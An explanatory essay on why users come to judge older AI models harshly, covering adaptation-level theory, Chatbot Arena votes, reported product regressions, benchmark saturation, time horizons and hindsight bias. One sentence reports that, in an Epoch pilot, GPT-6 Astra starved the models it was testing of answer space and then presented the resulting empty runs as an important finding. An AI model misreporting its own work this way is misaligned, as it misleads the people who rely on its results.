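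There is independent evidence that people get better at recognizing AI writing with experience. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are effective and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer had people read 300 non-fiction articles and judge whether a human or an AI had written each one. People who rarely used tools like ChatGPT did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. The five had no special training, and they relied on clues such as formality, a lack of originality and words that AI models overuse.

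A reader who notices these habits may give the same text less credit than a newcomer would. But readers can recognise a style without disliking it. The experiment also did not follow anyone from their first weeks with ChatGPT onwards, so it does not rule out that some of the frequent users were always more attentive readers.

Other evidence concerns what people expect of an AI. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is a human or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2023) included ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn a person's statements into questions. Judges mistook ELIZA for a human in more than a fifth of its conversations, a higher rate than for GPT-3.5. Several explained that it seemed too bad to be a modern AI, so they assumed they were talking to an unhelpful person.

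In the 1960s nobody could have reasoned this way, because there was no better AI to compare ELIZA with. These judges had come to expect so much of AI that they took a bad answer as a sign of a human. This shows that expectations changed, but not necessarily that standards of acceptance did. Other judges had other reasons, such as ELIZA's terse replies.

It is also uncertain whether better models caused the harsher votes on Arena. Rejections on a fixed pair rose by about 7.3 points for every 100-point rise in the site's average Elo rating. Over the whole period that comes to about 18 points, close to the total rise that Chen and colleagues estimated. But the average rating rose almost linearly over time (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. For example, more people may have begun to use chatbots for serious work,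 heard that chatbots invent facts, or stopped enjoying the novelty.

Two further checks failed to separate these causes. If each new leading model raised people's standards at once, rejections should have jumped when it arrived. They fell slightly when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by about five points when GPT-4o appeared in May. Chen and colleagues also looked at how people voted right after the site had assigned them a strong model, and found that they were no harsher in their next vote. That would be expected if standards adapt slowly, but also if exposure to better models has no effect at all.

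Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could establish whether rising exposure to stronger AI causes the harsher votes. Some people would use stronger AI and others weaker AI for a while, then everyone would rate the same saved answers. Until somebody runs it, this explanation is plausible but not established. The votes also end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising at the same rate over the next two years.

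### How a moving standard works

Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, could explain such a pattern. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference level that they form from all the similar things they have experienced. When those experiences get better, the reference level rises and the same thing seems worse. In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell named the overall consequence the hedonic treadmill. Improvements raise the reference level, so satisfaction drifts back to where it was.

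Software researchers more often explain satisfaction by comparing a product's performance with what users expected of it. This cannot easily explain the Arena votes, because the voters did not know which model they were judging. Their reference level must have come from something broader, such as AI models in general.

To see how adaptation changes opinions, suppose a user tries four models in turn, with qualities of 50, 60, 70 and 80. The user's standard starts at 40 and moves halfway towards the newest model's quality after each release.

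| Release | Quality of new model | Standard at release | New model's margin | First model's margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | +15 | +5 |
| 3 | 70 | 52.5 | +17.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 61.25 | +18.75 | −11.25 |

Each new model exceeds the standard by a little more than the last one did. The first model passed comfortably when it was new but fails from the third release on. Once the user has adapted to the fourth model, the standard is about 70.6 and the first model is almost 21 points below it.

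In general, suppose each model is better than the last by g. Let m be the newest model's margin over the standard, and let the standard close a fraction a of that margin after each release. The margin then falls to (1 − a)m, and the next model raises it to (1 − a)m + g. This equals the old margin when m = g/a, and for any a between 0 and 1 the margin moves towards that value. With g = 10 and a = 0.5, it tends to 20. In the table, the margin is first 10 points short of 20, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

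Once the margin has settled, the standard rises by g with every release, so each older model drops by another g relative to it. Users will then always find the newest model about equally impressive and the older ones worse than they remember them at release. Their opinion of the older models would change in the same way even if they had forecast all four qualities exactly.

By the same arithmetic, a user's enthusiasm is a poor measure of how fast models improve. A settled margin of 20 points could mean that models gain 10 points per release and the user's standard closes half the gap each time, or that they gain 4 points and the standard closes a fifth of the gap. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how fast the user adapts. A slowdown can also look like a failure. If a fifth model reached 85 instead of 90, it would still be the best so far, but the user might call it a disappointment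 because it would exceed the standard by about 14 points, less than the fourth model did.

The calculation leaves out a great deal, including that real models are better at some tasks and worse at others, and that people don't all try every release. Chen and colleagues' results support the direction of the movement, but they don't show that people close half the gap or any other particular fraction of it. Standards don't always rise, either. Chen and colleagues note that average ratings on one online labour market went up over time without a matching improvement in the work. Employers there were rating people and may have become reluctant to hurt them with a low score, whereas an anonymous vote on Arena hurts nobody.

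### Complaints about models that had changed

Some complaints that a model has declined are correct. In the best-known tests of such a decline, in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Techopedia's *Breaking Down the Transformative Journey of GPT Models in AI* lists the results. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But GPT-4 improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required several Wikipedia searches, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, got better at recognising primes.

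Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected to the prime-number test because the first version of the study used only prime numbers. A program could have scored 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 tended to call them prime and the June version tended to call them not prime. Both versions usually listed the divisors to check, then answered without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's usual answer had changed, but that both versions were about equally bad at the task.

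The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised test in which half the numbers were prime. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, about what the June version scored. A habit of answering "prime" doesn't easily explain the March version's 84%, so the revised test still suggests a real loss. The two teams disagree about how good the earlier version was.

Their criticism of the programming test is more convincing. The June version often put explanatory text around its code, which alone was enough to stop the program from running. The researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability (what it can do) and its behaviour (what it tends to do). A change in behaviour can still be a real decline for some users. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have stopped working, while a person who copied the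 code by hand would hardly have noticed.

A product can also get worse when its model stays the same. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers, and the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one fault that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Users sent to a wrong server were likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation, so a few had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

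The other two faults affected how the models picked their next word. Sometimes Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of an English answer. In rare cases the system dropped the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic's own tests had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users noticed the problems first, so complaints can contain information that test scores lack.

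Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a clearer case, in which users were right that Claude Code had got worse even though the underlying models had not. In March, Anthropic had lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Later that month, a faulty update made it repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. In April, the company instructed the model to keep its text very short, which lowered the score on one programming test by 3%. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

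Sometimes an investigation finds much less. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had been getting worse since a new model launched in September. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), said that a week's full-time search had found no single large fault. The team removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. It also found a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

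Part of the explanation lay in how people used Codex. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a summary and carries on. More and more sessions relied on these summaries, and the team's tests confirmed that the answers got worse with each one. Users had also connected Codex to more external tools. The model had not changed, but users were getting worse results because they used it under harder conditions. Users' higher standards may also have contributed, but the team did not measure them. OpenAI had an interest in finding no large fault, although it published several small ones.

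A similar dispute followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Chinese technology news outlet 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) that almost universal praise had turned into widespread complaints within days. Users said the model had become less intelligent, and many Chinese-speaking users believed OpenAI was passing their requests to a weaker model. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing power but offered no evidence beyond the complaints. Some users reported that an update on 15 September had helped but had not solved the problem.

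OpenAI had by then confirmed some of the faults. According to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tibo announced on 12 September that the team had fixed three of them:

- Some "skills", which are saved instructions for particular kinds of work, dated from earlier models. Astra applied them too often, or they kept it from checking its own work.
- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
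- Some wrongly configured servers gave measurably worse answers to the small part of the traffic that passed through them.

According to 财闻, the announcement neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI had been sending requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* separately advised developers to revise their old instructions to cut unnecessary text. People who kept instructions that had worked well with an older model could therefore get poor results from a better one and blame the new model.

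Rising standards probably don't explain the complaints about Astra, because the complaints came so quickly. At the pace that Chen and colleagues measured on Arena, the share of rejected answers would grow by about 0.4 percentage points in a week, which few people would notice. The faults that OpenAI confirmed could cause complaints within days, as could disappointment after an overstated launch or a few easy first tasks. The people who complained may also be different from those who had praised the model a few days before.

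## How large the measured gap between old and new models is

People who call GPT-4 weak in 2026 have probably used much better models since it came out. The votes on Chatbot Arena could not show how much this experience makes people judge older models more harshly, but the improvement in the models is easier to measure. The size of the measured gap depends on the test and on which older model you choose for comparison.

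### One prompt, five models

OpenAI has published a web page showing how its models from different years answered 14 prompts. In the first, OpenAI asks what the model would say if it could talk to a future OpenAI model. GPT-1, from 2018, produced something like dialogue from a novel, in which a speaker admits to being "a little confused". GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences about questioning somebody who might use a program for AI research, but none were addressed to the future model. The 2021 answer from text-davinci-001, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, contained a greeting to the future model and a request for advice on preparing for the future of AI.

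The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 began with a disclaimer that it had no personal desires, then listed five topics for such a conversation, including AI's effects on society. GPT-5 gave no disclaimer and offered conversational questions, such as "What did we get wrong?"

The improvement from GPT-2 to text-davinci-001 is obvious. Part of it comes from the form of the test, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 were built to continue text, and a bare question gives them little to continue. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is much harder to see. Some readers may even prefer GPT-4's list, which has more in it. The prompt has no correct answer and GPT-4 could already handle it, so it can't show what GPT-5 can do that GPT-4 could not.

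OpenAI also chose the prompts, and the page shows only one answer per model, so the comparison has much the same weakness as the hand-picked samples from GPT-2. Measuring the gap requires more tasks, chosen by someone other than OpenAI.

### Two steps between generations

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each step it looked for benchmarks that the AI community had cited widely in the years between the two models, especially those on which the older model struggled. It then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's. Epoch found dramatic improvements in both steps.

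Epoch chose the benchmarks this way to capture what it called "perceived progress". But a test on which the older model did badly leaves the newer one a lot of room to improve, so the method was likely to find large gains. The comparison therefore supports the claim that both steps were large on the tests people cared about at the time, but it can't show that they were equally large. Epoch also called the exercise difficult and subjective.

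Epoch had no score for the original GPT-4 on three of the benchmarks, so it used scores from later versions, in one case a version from April 2024. Those versions were probably better, so the true gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 was probably larger than Epoch reported.

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison because they measure all three models in the same unit. According to Epoch, the 50% time horizon rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-3 managed tasks that take a programmer nine seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes, and GPT-5 two hours and seventeen minutes.

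Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, took the smaller rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a sign of a relative slowdown, but noted that it had also taken less time. Once the time is accounted for, there is no slowdown. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and the 36-fold rise between them is about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and the 25-fold rise is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months.

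Even this comparison is fragile, because both steps depend on the estimate for GPT-4. If that estimate is too high, the first step looks too large and the second too small. The factors of 36 and 25 use METR's original estimate of 5.4 minutes. With METR's revised estimate of 3.5 minutes, and no change to the other two models, the steps would be 23-fold and 39-fold. These are not corrected figures, since a fair comparison would need new estimates for all three models on the same tasks, but they show that the estimates are too uncertain to say with confidence which step was larger. The total rise from GPT-3 to GPT-5, roughly 900-fold, does not depend on the estimate for GPT-4.

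### How saturation hides a gap

In August 2025 New Scientist reported that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, the article's writer, Alex Wilkins, gave two examples. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

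GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, which left only 14 points, so no later model could repeat a gain of 42 points, however good it was. By 2025, most benchmarks on which GPT-3 could score anything had the same problem, and most tests that could still challenge GPT-5 would have been far too hard for GPT-3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

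score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases, and it is steep when all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The table shows what these two models would score on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 4.

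| Difficulty of benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Visible gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 1.8 |
| 2.1 | 11.9% | 90.0% | 78.1 |
| 3.6 | 0.03% | 2.2% | 2.2 |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the easy benchmark would think progress had stopped, and someone who saw only the hardest would think both models were useless.

On the same curve, a second step as large as the rise from GPT-3's 44% on MMLU to 86% would bring the score to about 98%, a gain of 12 points. OpenAI's o3, which came out a few months before GPT-5, scored 93%, a gain of only 7 points. So saturation explains most of the difference between the two gains, but perhaps not all of it. Models may also have improved less at this kind of question, or mistakes in the questions may put the highest attainable score below 100%.

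Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most pairs of models don't need to have been tested on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middle model links the other two. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. As with Elo ratings, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

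A drawback of this method is that it reduces each model to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version that Epoch keeps up to date, has the same drawback. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

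### Two tests that started near zero

A single benchmark can still track progress well if models start near the bottom and the test doesn't change too much. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked for Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, has 50 problems, 48 of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer.

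When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5, then solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, a score that saturates the benchmark.

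The test changed during this period. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they were increasingly running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists a larger revision from June 2026, which corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer as first written, the best model of July 2025 would have solved about three of the remaining 29, or 10%. The corrections therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

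Another worry is that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath inflated its models' scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. If this had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, a difference that chance could explain, so there is no sign that access inflated that model's score.

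A score of 98% leaves little room to measure further progress, so Epoch needed a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The same model would look nearly perfect on one test and weak on the other, like GPT-5 in the first and last rows of the table.

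The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring ordinary work by giving AI agents real freelance projects, such as a ring design, a floor plan or an animated advertisement. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to that month's figures in the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

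Some of this came from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale, upgraded that software for the July results. Agents could now operate a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. With this setup GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, so the choice of model clearly mattered. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because it costs more to run, and the others had $50. The Center would have to test the older models with the same setup to find out how much it had added since October.

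The index also counts only finished successes. Fable 5's ring was far better than the rings from earlier models, but the improvement did not count because the ring still had crude prongs that a professional would not deliver. Such a score rises slowly while the work improves but remains unacceptable, then quickly once much of the work is close to acceptable. This may partly explain the jump from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months. People who accept or reject whole results from AI at work would see progress in the same uneven way.

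The measured gap also depends on who judges the work. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to accept about 3% of the earlier models' projects, as human evaluators had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.3%. One reason may be that checking such work requires opening it in professional software. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but it greatly overstated the gap between GPT-5.5 and the earlier models.

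### What people compared GPT-5 with

Many people had been expecting GPT-5 for a year by the time it appeared in August 2025. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* listed what OpenAI had released in the meantime: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. The article called the shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" a defining feature of the industry. The New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

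Reviewers mostly compared GPT-5 with models a few months old. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found it roughly level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a test of PhD-level science questions, and no better than Grok 4 on two tests of abstract puzzles. Its gain on FrontierMath was in line with the trend. Obsolete objected that people had judged GPT-4 differently in March 2023, when they compared it with GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, which dated from before there was much of a market for such models.

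The capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated show how much the choice of predecessor matters.

| Older model | Months before GPT-5 | Capability | GPT-5's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 4 | 2.51 | 0.14 |

A subscriber who had been using o3 got about an eighth of the improvement that someone switching directly from GPT-4 would have got. But the new model came out 29 months after GPT-4 and less than four months after o3, and its lead over each works out at about 0.04 a month. Its lead over GPT-4o grew faster, at about 0.06 a month, because GPT-4o was only slightly more capable than GPT-4 despite arriving 14 months later.

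These figures are for o3 and GPT-5 at their high settings, which many users did not get. In ChatGPT, a router decided how much reasoning each request received, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed at launch. Some of the disappointment may therefore have been with answers from a weaker part of the system.

If a measure doubles every T months, two models released t months apart differ by a factor of 2^(t/T). METR found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, models released 28 months apart differ by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, while models released 3.5 months apart differ by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Eight consecutive 3.5-month steps produce the 16-fold difference, since (2^0.5)⁸ = 16.

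The same rate of progress can look different depending on how often a person tries new models. Someone who tries one every 28 months sees a large improvement each time, while someone who tries every release sees many small ones. If they go back to the model from 28 months ago, both will find it equally far behind. This may be why people can find each launch underwhelming and still think models from two years earlier are hopeless.

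Faster releases could even hide an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing around April 2024. It linked the faster growth to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. After the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. The August 2025 articles about a slowdown appeared during this faster period.

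Reviewers had good reason to compare GPT-5 with o3 and Grok 4. People choosing a model need to know how it performs against the others on sale, so GPT-5's narrow lead was useful news for them. It also showed that OpenAI was no longer as far ahead of its rivals as it had been in 2023. But it was a mistake to treat a comparison between competing models as a measure of how fast the whole field was moving.

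Launches in 2026 have come at even shorter intervals. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, put GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, released only about ten weeks earlier. The company's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had given the older model a score of 61 in September, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score on the index was about 57. The model had not changed, so the company had presumably made the index harder. Comparing the older model's September score with the newer model's November score would have shown a gain of about one point instead of five.

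### Where the measures disagree

Epoch has also tested whether its benchmark scores carry over to its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, that six models attempted. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results with an average of 65%, according to the summary by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

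Epoch would have rejected every one of those results or sent it back for changes, so the 65% figure does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. The requirements they missed were often the ones that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

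Epoch repeated the test in November with the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. Models that tie on the index can therefore differ in how useful they are for a given job.

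The 17-point gap also needs some caution because the test had only 11 tasks. A model that failed two completely and matched its rival on the rest could trail by 18 points, so a couple of tasks might account for most of the gap. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) got a different order from another test of professional work, which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it poor at software engineering. The two tests covered different jobs, so neither result refutes the other.

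Testers can also remove tasks that models have solved. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping the task made sense for finding out what models still can't do, but an average over the remaining tasks will understate how much models have improved because it leaves out their clearest successes.

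Time horizons also have limits. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A 25-fold longer horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how many freelance projects a model can complete. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

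These disagreements matter most when two models are close, and they don't change the conclusion that GPT-4 was far behind GPT-5 at mathematics, programming and long tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, GPT-5 solved 65% of the problems, while GPT-4 Turbo, an improvement on the first GPT-4, solved 2.8%. A joint scale built from dozens of benchmarks puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 more than a unit apart, which is almost two years of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models. Each of these measures could be wrong by a good deal and GPT-5 would still be ahead.

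How much of that gap a person notices depends on what they ask the models to do, as OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judged that it would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses.

Some users preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, even though GPT-4o was 0.88 units less capable on the joint scale, nearly as far behind as GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made the new model the only choice in ChatGPT without notice, and many users asked for GPT-4o back. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the company restored earlier models for paying customers.

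The faulty router may explain part of the preference for GPT-4o, and so may the annoyance of losing a familiar product overnight. A fair test would have let people use both models for a few weeks, with both working properly. But we have no reason to assume that the preference would have disappeared. Mathematics and programming benchmarks don't measure whether people like a model's tone or enjoy talking to it, and a newer model can be worse in those respects. Users who wanted GPT-4o for its conversation could be right that it suited them better, even if GPT-5's higher benchmark scores were accurate.

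## How memory and hindsight alter earlier judgements

Rerunning an unchanged model years after its release doesn't reproduce people's first impressions of it, and most users never wrote theirs down. When they say that GPT-3 amazed them in 2020, or that they expected GPT-4, they rely on memory, and by then they know which models came next. Psychologists have found that knowing an outcome changes what people believe they thought, or would have thought, beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias.

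### Fischhoff's experiments

In classic experiments from 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real but little-known events (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of the original paper). One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group of students read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of these groups were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

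Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2%. Believing the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people rated the ending they had read as more likely than people who had read no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

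The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Raising the probability of an outcome after learning that it happened is sometimes justified, because people can learn from the outcome. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, that person can reasonably put the chance of a Gurkha win above 50%.

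In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

These students had made no forecasts of their own that they could misremember. To study how people remember their forecasts, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Just before the trips, people estimated the chance of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events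 they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A good many events they had thought very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost none of these as having seemed very unlikely.

Later attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three. In 2021, Chen et al. repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda et al. (2025) did not find the effect. The original figures are therefore better evidence that hindsight can shift a judgement than of how much it will shift any particular one.

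### Hindsight about AI models

A GPT-3 user in 2020 might have given an AI a 10% chance of reaching the top tenth of a simulated bar exam within three years. After OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had done so, this user could make several errors. They might remember having said 30%, which is the error in the Nixon study. They might remember the 10% correctly but now feel that, given the state of AI in 2020, the result was almost inevitable, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". Or they might believe that any attentive person could have predicted it.

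It is easy to confuse the belief that a result was inevitable with the belief that it was foreseeable. If bigger models were always going to acquire this skill, GPT-4's result was in a sense inevitable, but it was foreseeable only if somebody in 2020 had grounds for expecting it. A written forecast protects against misremembering what one predicted, but not against the other two errors. Someone who reads their own "10%" in an old email can still think the success was inevitable and that they were foolish to miss it. All three errors make GPT-4 seem less surprising than it was.

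Memory and hindsight can also make a user remember GPT-3 as less impressive than they found it at the time. If the user now sees GPT-3 as an obvious step towards GPT-4, their amazement seems unreasonable, and they may doubt that they ever felt it. GPT-3's silly mistakes may now look like the decisive fact about it, as the officers' caution did to students who believed the British had won, and the user may feel that they recognised the model's weakness from the start.

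Fischhoff suggests that when people try to reconstruct what they used to think, they may start from what they know now and adjust too little. Suppose a user rated GPT-3 at 9 out of 10 in 2020 and rates it at 3 today. If their memory of the first rating has moved 30% of the way towards the present one, they will recall a 7.2 and think their opinion fell by 4.2 points, when it fell by 6. This error makes changes of mind look smaller, so it cannot explain why people report dramatic ones about old models.

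But people can also remember the past as more different from the present than it was. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used a survey that followed 2,390 American adults for about 18 years. At the start, the participants rated their lives at 7.91 out of 10 on average. About nine years later they rated their current lives at 7.98, but recalled their lives of ten years earlier as only 7.45. They remembered an improvement of about half a point, although their average rating had hardly changed. An AI user could similarly exaggerate a change by remembering more amazement in 2020 than they felt. When Altman recalled in 2024 how people had received GPT-3, he left out the critics, including himself.

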